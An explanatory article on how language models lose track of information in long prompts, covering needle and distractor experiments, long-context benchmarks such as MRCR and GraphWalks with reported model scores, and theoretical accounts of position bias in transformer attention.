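*Context Rot*, published in July 2025 by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, popularised the term in its title. All three work at Chroma, which sells software that retrieves relevant passages for AI applications, so the company benefits if customers distrust long prompts. Chroma has published its code, so anyone can rerun the tests. The 18 models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since superseded.

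Most of the experiments are needle tests, in which the model must retrieve a short item, the needle, from long filler text. Hong and colleagues used either Paul Graham's essays or research papers as filler, and tested eight prompt lengths and 11 needle positions.

The researchers first varied how closely the needle matched the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate. They wrote eight needles that answered it, some in words close to the question and others more loosely, and used software to score how similar each needle was in meaning to the question. The better models found even the loosely matched needles in short prompts, but in longer prompts they missed these more often than the closely matched ones. The needle's position made no notable difference. With one of the four combinations of filler and needle, the best models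 seemed almost unaffected by length, but this did not hold in the other experiments.

Next, they added distractors. In the needle, the classmate's best tip was to write every week, while the distractors gave, for example, the classmate's worst advice or a professor's best tip. One distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the drops were larger in longer prompts. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

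Hong and colleagues also compared essays and papers in their original form with versions that had the same sentences in random order. The models did better with the shuffled text, even though an inserted fact should be easier to notice when it interrupts a coherent argument. The researchers have no explanation for this, but it shows that the way a prompt is organised can affect the result even when its length stays the same.

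A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant excerpts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the excerpts. Extended reasoning raised both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates when the user attended a gardening workshop and planted tomatoes, though both were there. The full history also requires the model to search and sometimes contains distractors, so this comparison measures how much pasting in everything hurts performance in practice, rather than the effect of length alone.

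Finally, the models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words, such as "apple" repeated with a single "apples" somewhere in it. All of them got worse as the sequence grew. They put the different word in the wrong place, stopped early or kept writing until they hit the output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. The answer grows with the prompt, so the errors may come from writing a long answer rather than from reading a long prompt.

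### Tests on newer models

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a self-contained problem and labelled the plays "old data". The whole problem is in one piece at the end, so the model doesn't have to search for anything, and the filler is ordinary visible text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 400 olympiad-level maths problems and 198 advanced science questions.

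| Model | Maths alone | Maths after plays | Science alone | Science after plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. Gemini lost nothing on the science questions, and its loss on the maths was ten problems out of 400, which could be chance. gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points on science, which is too large a drop to be chance. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical proofs, the two models they retested scored almost the same. On programming problems, with less added text, the same two models lost only one or two points.

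All five models also wrote less reasoning when the plays were in the prompt. On the maths problems, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from about 24,000 tokens to 12,000. Rodionov and colleagues tested an older Qwen model on easier problems to see where the reasoning got shorter. The model used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that, when it would normally check its answer.

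They then added a sentence to the shortened working, telling the model to check everything again. With the plays still in the prompt, this raised Gemma's maths score from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, the same working and sentence brought it to 71.8%, close to its normal score. The extra text apparently makes the model check less and makes its checks less effective. This could explain why two of the models lost most of their accuracy on medium or hard problems and little on easy ones.

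*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports, as Du and colleagues did, that accuracy fell as irrelevant text was added around unchanged evidence. Other recent studies found little or no effect. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items to process in one prompt and padded each one with sentences such as "The sky is blue." The padding more than doubled the average length, but success rates stayed broadly the same as long as the number of items did not change.

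Agents do worse on longer jobs, but their growing contexts do not seem to be the main reason. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in ordinary runs and 33% in runs with padded contexts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Padding lowered success at every number of steps, so the extra length did some harm, but it did not make the decline steeper. Compressing the context did, cutting the odds by about 50% per doubling. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that among coding agents' runs with similar context lengths, scores still fell as the tasks required more interdependent repairs.

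These results are compatible if length mainly harms long chains of reasoning. Looking up a stated code or processing a simple item takes little reasoning, while an olympiad problem takes many steps, including checks that a model can skip. No study has yet tested this directly by giving the same models both kinds of task with the same filler.

### Separating length from distractors

Researchers can measure the effect of distractors by keeping the prompt length fixed and changing what the other text says. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) did this with prompts that contained one excerpt with the answer and a fixed number without it. Replacing the strongest competing excerpts with weaker ones helped the model recover answers while the prompts stayed nearly the same length.

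Yinuo Liu reports a much larger effect than the six or seven points that Cuconasu and colleagues found. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the small Qwen model found at least 96% of the codes among neutral text, but only 11% to 21% when the filler was other sentences about secret codes. Most of the drop seems to have come from sentences that gave the river a second code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with at least one. Codes for other things made little difference.

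A second code for the river contradicts the first, and nothing in the prompt shows which is correct. A model that gives the second code has not neglected anything, so these figures overstate the harm that distractors do. The distractors in the Chroma report are a fairer test because a careful reader can rule out each of them. They did more harm in long prompts than in short ones, so a longer prompt also hurts more when it contains distractors.

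*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested models on questions about sets of documents and found that the first few hard distractors cause a disproportionate share of the drop in accuracy. Removing 90% of the hard distractors may therefore recover only a fraction of the lost accuracy.

In the buyer's brief, the pages on the supplier's history probably won't stop a good model from finding the 90-day clause, though they might make it less likely to check its date arithmetic. The paragraph on notice for price changes could lead the model to give a wrong date even in a two-page brief. If the buyer cuts the history but keeps that paragraph, the prompt will be much shorter but still contain the more likely cause of a mistake.

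## What do long-context benchmarks show, and what do they leave out?

Long-context benchmarks show that the best models can now find almost anything in a very long prompt if the question says what to look for. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 96.3% on a test of reproducing one of eight similar items from prompts of up to about a million tokens. Models tend to do worse when they have to combine many parts of a prompt. The best-known benchmarks don't test whether a model notices an important fact that nobody asked about.

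### From one needle to many

In November 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among Paul Graham's essays, then asked GPT-4 for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He repeated this with many prompt lengths and positions for the hidden sentence, or "needle", and the test soon became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2024 it had also become too easy, and Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of needles in prompts of a million tokens or more. The needle is easy to find because a sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays on start-ups, and the question repeats most of the sentence's words.

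Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia made the task harder in *RULER*, a set of 13 tasks. Some hide several needles and ask for all of them, or surround the right one with others of the same form. In a tracing task, one line sets a variable to a number, another line far away sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on. The model has to name every variable that ends up with that number. In an aggregation task, the model has to report the most frequent words in a long list, so no single line contains the answer. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens, and a different pass mark would have changed the count.

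*NoLiMa*, by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), keeps the single needle but removes the wording it shares with the question. For example, the needle might state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so the model has to know that the opera house is there. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short prompts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell below half of their short-prompt scores. Because the models could answer in short prompts, these drops fit the definition of neglect better than most benchmark results do. They are also consistent with Chroma's finding that added length reduces performance most when the needle only loosely matches the question.

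The buyer's question about yoghurt is an example. The clause on page 27 refers to refrigerated goods and may not mention yoghurt, so the model has to connect the two while searching 40 pages.

### One MRCR item, worked through

Developers now often report scores on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a test that Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed in 2024. OpenAI published its own version and corrected it in December 2025. The corrected version, MRCR v2, has eight needles in its hardest setting.

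Each prompt is a long, artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. Suppose the user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times, in identical words, and gets a different poem each time. In the final message, the user asks the model to reproduce the sixth one, with a given string of random characters in front. The model has to find the tapir poems, keep track of their order, ignore poems about other animals and other kinds of text about tapirs, and copy the right poem.

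An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the correct poem and calculates a match ratio:

match ratio = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

If the sixth poem has 900 characters and the model copies it exactly, the ratio is 2 × 900 ÷ 1,800, or 1. If the model copies the first 600 characters and stops, the ratio is 2 × 600 ÷ 1,500, or 0.8. If the model instead copies the third poem, also 900 characters long, and the program finds matching fragments totaling 90 characters, the ratio is 2 × 90 ÷ 1,800, or 0.1.

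The published score is the average of these ratios, so a score of 78% does not mean the model picked the right poem 78% of the time. Copying errors can lower the score, and a wrong poem can still get a little credit. If every wrong poem scored 0.1, as in this example, a model that copied one of the eight poems at random would score about 21%.

### Scores near one million tokens

Most of the scores below come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. The first five rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is second-hand, from the online article *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. All scores are for MRCR v2 with eight needles and prompts of roughly 512,000 to one million tokens.

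| Model | Score (%) | Who ran the test | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | Anthropic | Up to 64,000 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | Context Arena | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6 | Context Arena | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | Anthropic | Up to 64,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | Anthropic | Maximum effort; model decides how long to reason |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | Anthropic, reported second-hand | Not given in the article's table |
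| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | OpenAI | Best result at any effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | OpenAI | Best result at any effort |

The low scores at the top of the table are close to guessing. Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8% on prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 18.5% on much longer ones, and a model that could do the task at either length would be unlikely to score higher on the longer prompts. Sonnet 4.5 was also a smaller model than Opus 4.6. The previous Opus model was Opus 4.5, which had no million-token window, although The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* calls Sonnet 4.5 the predecessor. Sonnet 4.5's 18.5% and Opus 4.6's 76% therefore come from models that differ in size as well as generation.

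The only independent runs in the table are by Context Arena, a group that tests models on MRCR. On the shorter prompts, Context Arena scored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 63.9%, while OpenAI reported 70.0%. A difference of five or six points between two companies' models could therefore be due to how each company ran the test.

OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all effort settings, so a user who picks one setting in advance may get a lower score. Even so, the 22.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is large, and OpenAI measured both models the same way. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5% and Astra 100%. Astra did worse on prompts longer than 512,000 tokens, getting at most about four poems in every hundred wrong if every other copy was perfect.

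Outsiders cannot fully repeat Anthropic's runs because some of the longest prompts exceeded the limit for customers. Anthropic found that these prompts came to more than a million tokens with its models' tokenizer, and it ran them with an internal setting. On the prompts that fit within the limit, Opus 4.6 scored within one point of the figure in the table.

### Why did Opus 4.7 do worse?

The reported fall from 78.3% to 32.2% is the largest reversal in the series. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi reports a drop on shorter prompts too, with Opus 4.7 scoring 59.2% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.6 and 79.3% for GPT-5.4. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also lists a regression on tests with several needles.

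According to the article that gives the 32.2% figure, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 does much better on this kind of retrieval with 64,000 tokens for reasoning. thezvi suspects that this is the cause. Users can no longer set a fixed reasoning budget for Opus 4.7, which always adjusts how much it reasons. A large budget should help on MRCR, since a model can write down each tapir poem it finds, number them and then copy the right one.

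The loss of the fixed budget cannot be the whole explanation, though. Opus 4.6 scored almost as well when it set its own reasoning length, with 76.0% near a million tokens and 93.0% at 256,000. If reasoning length is the cause, Opus 4.7 must also reason less on these questions than Opus 4.6 did when each sets its own length. Comparing how many tokens the two models wrote on the same questions would help settle this.

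thezvi quotes a user whose experience suggests the opposite. The user gives each new model the same unpublished 160-kilobyte story, in which several characters lie to each other or are confused, and reports that Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently. This is a single anecdote, but the task is much closer to ordinary reading than copying the sixth of eight poems.

### GraphWalks reverses the ranking

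GraphWalks, another test published by OpenAI, fills the prompt with a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each node's name is a string of random-looking characters. In the "parents" task, the model must list every node with an arrow pointing to a given node. In the breadth-first search task, it must list every node a given number of steps from a starting node.

Suppose arrows lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to D and E. The parents of D are B and C. The nodes exactly two steps from A are D and E, but the model can only look for them after it has found B and C. If it misses the arrow from A to C, it will also miss E. The parents task is closer to a word search, since the model knows from the start which name to look for.

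The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If four nodes are correct and the model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives these F1 scores, in percent:

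| Model | Search, 256K | Search, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 95.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 93.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

At a million tokens, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on both tasks, even though it had done far worse on MRCR, so the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite order. Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at maximum effort but only 16.3% on the search task with prompts of about the same length. Its ability to pick out a requested poem evidently did not carry over to following a chain of links through the whole prompt.

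A benchmark's label can also mislead readers about the length of its prompts. In February, Anthropic reported a score of 38.7% for Opus 4.6 on the "1M" version of the search task, which contained 100 problems of 256,000 tokens and 100 of about a million. When Anthropic separated the two lengths in May, the model scored 61.1% on the shorter problems and 16.3% on the longer ones, which average to 38.7%. The score reported in February was therefore more than twice the model's score at about a million tokens.

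Anthropic also corrected two flaws in the test. The original scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered that no nodes qualified, and the original question did not specify whether to list nodes at exactly a given distance or up to that distance. The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, and Anthropic does not say whether OpenAI made the same corrections, so the comparison among the Claude models is more reliable than the comparison with GPT-5.5.

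### Tests that need the whole input

*OOLONG*, by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), tests models with questions whose answers depend on most of the prompt. In the artificial half of the test, the model has to classify each short text in a long list and then answer questions such as which category is the most common or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many dice rolls of a certain kind occurred.

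Each step is easy on its own, but the model has to take hundreds of them without skipping any and keep a running count. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible today. The design is still useful because it exposes incomplete reading in a way that needle tests cannot. A model that reads nine tenths of the list will find nine out of ten needles, but it may get nearly every exact count wrong.

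The buyer might ask, for example, how many of the supplier's deadlines fall before Christmas. A model could find any single deadline she named and still give her the wrong number.

### Long coding tasks instead of long prompts

Anthropic has moved away from MRCR. The long-context section of its system card for Opus 4.8 contains only GraphWalks. The same section of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, contains only ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one working session and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8.

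There is a case for the change, since few real prompts contain eight near-identical poems and a company that wants to sell a coding agent has good reason to test it on code. Anthropic argues that ProgramBench is closer to practical use and that the sessions cover context lengths up to a million tokens.

ProgramBench is a much weaker measure of neglect, however. It doesn't test the model with the same information in a short prompt, so a failed test may come from poor programming as easily as from an overlooked line in the documentation. Each of the five sessions also starts with a fresh context and continues from the code written so far. The rise from 83% to 93% therefore shows the effect of more working time and doesn't measure how well the model uses a full window. Two months earlier, Anthropic had listed the benchmark under its own heading as a test of agents.

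MRCR also resembles real tasks more than it seems to. A contract negotiation may leave five versions of the same clause in one email thread, and a lawyer may need the third. Anthropic dropped the test straight after a model had done badly on it, which made it harder to tell whether scores recovered in its later models. OpenAI's announcement of Astra doesn't help, because its table has columns for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but gives no MRCR scores for them.

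### What nobody asked for

The Decoder describes MRCR as a test of finding hidden information, but the final message states the topic, form and number of the poem to find. The model is therefore told that the item exists and can check whether it has found the right one. A score of 96.3% shows that GPT-6 Astra can nearly always locate and copy an item under those conditions, among strong distractors and in prompts longer than most people will ever write.

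People who write long prompts usually want more than this. Suppose page 31 of the brief says that changing the delivery date of refrigerated goods counts as a new order and restarts the notice period. If the buyer asked what page 31 says about changed delivery dates, any current model should be able to tell her. But she is more likely to ask the model to write to the supplier and move the yoghurt delivery to 8 December, without mentioning notice periods. A careful human assistant would see the problem and warn her before sending anything, while a model could write a good email that makes her lose the right to cancel.

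A request like this contains no description that the model can match against the text, so the model has to check whether each passage affects the task, including passages on subjects the buyer never raised. NoLiMa comes slightly closer to this kind of request by wording the question differently from the relevant text, and OOLONG by making most of the prompt relevant, but the questions in both still specify what kind of thing to look for. Listing every candidate and counting probably helps on MRCR, but it doesn't help when the request doesn't specify what to list.

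A model may also find a rule and still not follow it. OpenAI writes that its earlier models sometimes treated a follow-up message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It says Astra handles follow-up messages better, but an MRCR score could not show whether that is true, because copying a sentence that contains a constraint is a different task from working within that constraint.

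Researchers could measure whether models notice unrequested facts by running a removal test on the sentence from page 31, and on similar sentences in many other briefs. The measure would be:

noticing rate = share of answers that give the warning with the sentence present − share that give it with the sentence removed

Without the subtraction, a model that warns about notice periods in every email would get full marks. Researchers would also need to run the same test with two-page briefs. If a model misses the problem even there, the cause is poor judgement about deliveries rather than the length of the prompt.

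## Why do models lose track of some parts of a prompt?

Researchers have several partial explanations but no complete one. A longer prompt leaves less attention for each token. Information flows only forwards through the text, which favours the start of the prompt, while other features of the model's design favour the end. Training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. Some of these claims are proved mathematically, but only for simplified models, and others rest on experiments with small models. None of this work traces a missed clause in a long document to a single cause.

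### The attention formula and dilution

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a state, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates using the states of other tokens. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each pick out different tokens.

To update token i, a head computes a query q_i from that token's state. It also computes a key k_j and a value v_j for every token j that token i can draw on. The query and the key determine how well two tokens match, and the value holds the information to pass on. The score for each pair is:

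s_ij = (q_i · k_j) ÷ √d

Here q_i · k_j means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with that length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = e^(s_ij) ÷ (sum of e^(s_ik) over all available tokens k)

The constant e is about 2.718. Every weight is above zero, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each value v_j by its weight a_ij and adds the results.

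Because the total is fixed, extra tokens dilute the weight of the ones that matter. Suppose the head is looking for one token whose score is g points above those of all the others, which are equal. In a prompt of n tokens, its weight is:

e^g ÷ (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 8, the weight is about 0.75 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 0.23 at 10,000 and 0.03 at 100,000. To keep a weight of 0.75 at 100,000 tokens, the token would need a lead of about 12.6 points.

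The same formula may explain why distractors can do more harm than unrelated text of the same length. A distractor that scores as high as the right token takes as much weight as about 2,981 (e^8) ordinary tokens. Adding one such distractor to the 1,000-token prompt cuts the right token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43.

Real models need not follow this curve, because their scores are unequal and training can widen the gaps. Xiang measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Before training, the median gap was about 2 points. After training, it was 17 to 18 points in the first three layers. A token with a 17-point lead over all the others would keep 96% of the weight even in a million-token prompt. But Xiang measured the top token's lead over the lowest-scoring one, so other tokens could still score close to the top and leave it with little weight.

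Models also have many heads and layers. One head may give most of its weight to the buyer's 90-day clause while the others give it little, and later tokens can pick up the information and pass it on. Even a small weight may be enough if later layers amplify the information from the clause. A trained model can therefore partly overcome dilution, so the formula can't be used to predict how often the model will miss the clause.

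### Why the causal mask favours early tokens

A token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it, a rule called the causal mask. This is why 2023 models did much better at looking up random strings when the question came both before and after the list.

The mask also gives early tokens more chances to influence the result. If each token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can use, the third token's state after one layer is an equal mixture of all three tokens, and the second token's state is an equal mixture of the first two. In the second layer, the third token gets the first token's information directly and also through the other two states. The first token then makes up 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 61.1%, of the third token's state. The table shows how the third token's mixture changes.

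| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this also happens when attention is uneven. In their model, the first token's share of every later token's mixture approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. The proof assumes fixed limits on the numbers used to compute queries and keys and on the combined effect of the value steps. These limits keep every attention weight above some minimum, so information from the first token can always reach later tokens.

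The mixture still converges, but more slowly, when each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. If all tokens in an opening block can instead attend to each other, the mixture converges on that block as a whole.

The mathematical model is much simpler than a real language model. It has one head per layer and leaves out the residual connections, which carry each token's old state forward. It also predicts a collapse onto the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. A complete collapse would make a fact on page 1 as useless as one on page 20, so the theorem does not explain why whole passages near the start have an advantage in the U-shaped curve.

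### Attention sinks

Real models have attention sinks, which *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes as the first few tokens of a text, which get disproportionately high attention weights. They get this weight even when they carry little meaning. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so when there is no useful information for the head to retrieve, the weight still has to go somewhere harmless.

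Wu and colleagues connect sinks with the causal mask, because the first token is the only one that can reach every other token directly or indirectly. They cite earlier experiments that fit this idea. When all the tokens in an opening block could attend to each other, sinks appeared on all of them. Replacing softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero weakened the sinks.

A sink can have a high attention weight even when the model isn't using the start of the prompt. Xiang found that attention weights in trained models were a poor guide to how much of the prompt's information remained, because sinks took much of the weight without carrying anything specific to that prompt. If a chart shows heavy attention on page 1 of the buyer's brief, the cause could be a sink on the first word.

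### How position encoding can favour nearby tokens

The attention formula doesn't include the distance between tokens, so models need some way to represent the order of the text. One simple method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens from each attention score. Many open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding instead.

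Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query arrow and a key arrow add most to the score when they point the same way. If both tokens move 50 places later, both arrows turn further by the same amount and the score stays the same, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

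Each pair of numbers turns at its own speed. Wu and colleagues give about 1/10,000 of a radian per token as a typical speed for the slowest pair. If two arrows turning at that speed would point the same way without rotation, their contribution to the score falls by less than 1% at a distance of 1,000 tokens and by 46% at 10,000, so they favour nearby tokens only gradually. A pair that turns by one radian per token goes full circle about every six tokens, so its contribution keeps rising and falling with distance. Training can also produce arrows that line up best when tokens are some distance apart, which would favour those tokens over nearer ones.

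The proof that rotary encoding favours nearby tokens therefore holds only under narrow conditions. Wu and colleagues consider only the slowest pair, assume that its arrows are nearly aligned before rotation, and require the text to be short enough that the pair turns at most half a circle, which takes about 31,000 tokens at the typical speed.

Xiang found a less regular pattern in a trained model. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, later tokens' attention to the prompt fell roughly in proportion to distance but oscillated by about 30% around that trend. Xiang suspects that rotary components were cancelling each other out but did not test this.

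### Does the design produce a U-shape?

With the causal mask favouring the start and position encoding favouring the end, it is tempting to conclude that the middle loses out. The mathematics is less simple. For the ALiBi penalty, Wu and colleagues prove that the influence of a token x places back is, up to constant factors, proportional to:

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

In this formula, t is the number of layers, m is the penalty per token of distance, and C(t + x, x) is the number of routes by which information can travel x tokens through the layers. Longer distances have more routes but a larger penalty. The result peaks at a distance of about t ÷ (e^m − 1), which for 32 layers is roughly 300 tokens with a penalty of 0.1 and 50 tokens with a penalty of 0.5.

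A curve with one peak in the middle is nearly the opposite of a U. The constant factors allow other shapes, so the formula is compatible with a U-shaped curve but does not explain one.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, the networks still favoured the start, and deeper networks favoured it more strongly. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the right item always came first or last in the training examples. The U-shape therefore depended on the training data, even in the work that offers the leading explanation based on model design.

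Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the missing residual connections. In a real model, a layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing state instead of replacing it. Their theory represents this as a mixture:

new state = (1 − λ) × old state + λ × information from attention

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from layer to layer. In the three-token example, λ was 1. If λ is 0.2 instead, the third token's mixture after three layers is 19.3% first token, 15.6% second and 65.1% third. These shares form a lopsided U, even without position encoding or training.

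The theory includes proofs of three effects in models with a limited number of layers. Each additional layer of attention shifts influence towards the start of the text. A smaller λ shifts it towards the end, and so does any position encoding that favours recent tokens. The proofs assume that later tokens never direct a larger share of their attention to the start than earlier tokens do. Real models break this assumption slightly, and those with rotary encoding do so in about 0.4% of the comparisons. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that the three effects always add up to a U-shape.

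They also revise the prediction of collapse. If the values of λ over infinitely many layers have a finite sum, later tokens keep some influence, and if the sum is infinite, the first token takes over. This helps explain why deep models do not collapse in practice, but the theorem does not establish what any real model will do, because real models have finitely many layers.

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared its predictions with measurements from ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured each token's influence by how much a tiny change to it would alter the probability of the predicted next token. Many of the measured curves of influence against position in the prompt were U-shaped. They then calculated how far, on average, influence would have to move along the prompt to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. Across 30 combinations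 of model and text collection, this distance averaged 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% for the theory without residual connections.

The researchers also tested the theory by making attention stronger or weaker relative to the residual connections in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether the bias towards the start or the end would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons.

The theory fits well partly because the researchers measured λ in the trained models and, for models with rotary encoding, also used their average attention patterns. The theory therefore shows how these inputs combine into a U-shape, but training may have determined some of the inputs. The main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, less than a page, and the longest texts had 2,048. Most importantly, the tests measured influence on the next token. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave to future work how that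 influence relates to whether a model answers a question correctly.

### The account from training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, attribute the U-shape to what a model has to retrieve during training. Predicting some text requires information from anywhere earlier in it, while predicting other text requires mostly the last few words. A model trained on both may learn to favour the beginning and end of a prompt. Their evidence is experimental, and they give no formal derivation.

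Researchers trained three models from scratch, two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to repeat the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random, so it had to repeat the words nearest the end most often. A combined task required both.

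After training on free recall alone, the models repeated nearly every word and tended to start from the beginning of the list. After training on running span alone, they did best on words near the end. When trained on both tasks together, both GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model's accuracy remained nearly perfect, but it now started recalling from either end of the list.

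The preference for the end arises because the training examples required those words more often. The preference for the start is harder to explain, since free recall required every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing text in one direction. They trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary, strongly favoured the start. T5, part of which can use the whole list at once in both directions, had no such preference. These designs differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not establish that one-way processing is necessary for this preference.

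The researchers also tested the role of attention sinks by disrupting whole layers that contained strong ones. Free recall got worse across the list, most of all for the first word, while running span did not change significantly. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. Disrupting attention at other positions in the list had only local effects. This is good evidence that the disrupted layers help with retrieval over long distances, at least in these models, but weaker evidence about the sinks themselves, since disrupting an entire layer also affects whatever else that layer does.

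The results were similar for a task closer to ordinary text prediction, in which a model was given a list of symbols and then had to continue a short sequence taken from it. When some sequences came from anywhere in the list and others mostly from the end, the GPT-2 models again had a clear U-shaped curve, while the Llama model had a much shallower one.

These experiments show that a mixture of retrieval tasks can produce a U-shape, but not that ordinary training text contains such a mixture. To test that, researchers would have to measure how often predicting the next word in books, code and web pages requires information from each distance, then train comparable language models on text with those proportions changed.

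Further training can make the dip in the middle shallower without changing the model's design. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent, as it trained on more long texts. At first, in prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was worst at predicting the answer when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through. As training continued, its predictions for facts in the middle improved substantially.

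### Layer-by-layer measurements

In January 2026, Rahimi and colleagues estimated how much the state at each position contributed to the prediction of the next word, for each layer of four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time. Each word therefore appeared in all ten positions, which cancelled out differences in importance between words.

If every position mattered equally, the last two of the ten would account for 20% of the total. They accounted for 30% to 40% in early layers, and their share rose until nearly all of it belonged to the last word in the final layer. The first two positions mattered most in early layers, where they accounted for more than 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. With 50-word windows, there was also a dip in the middle.

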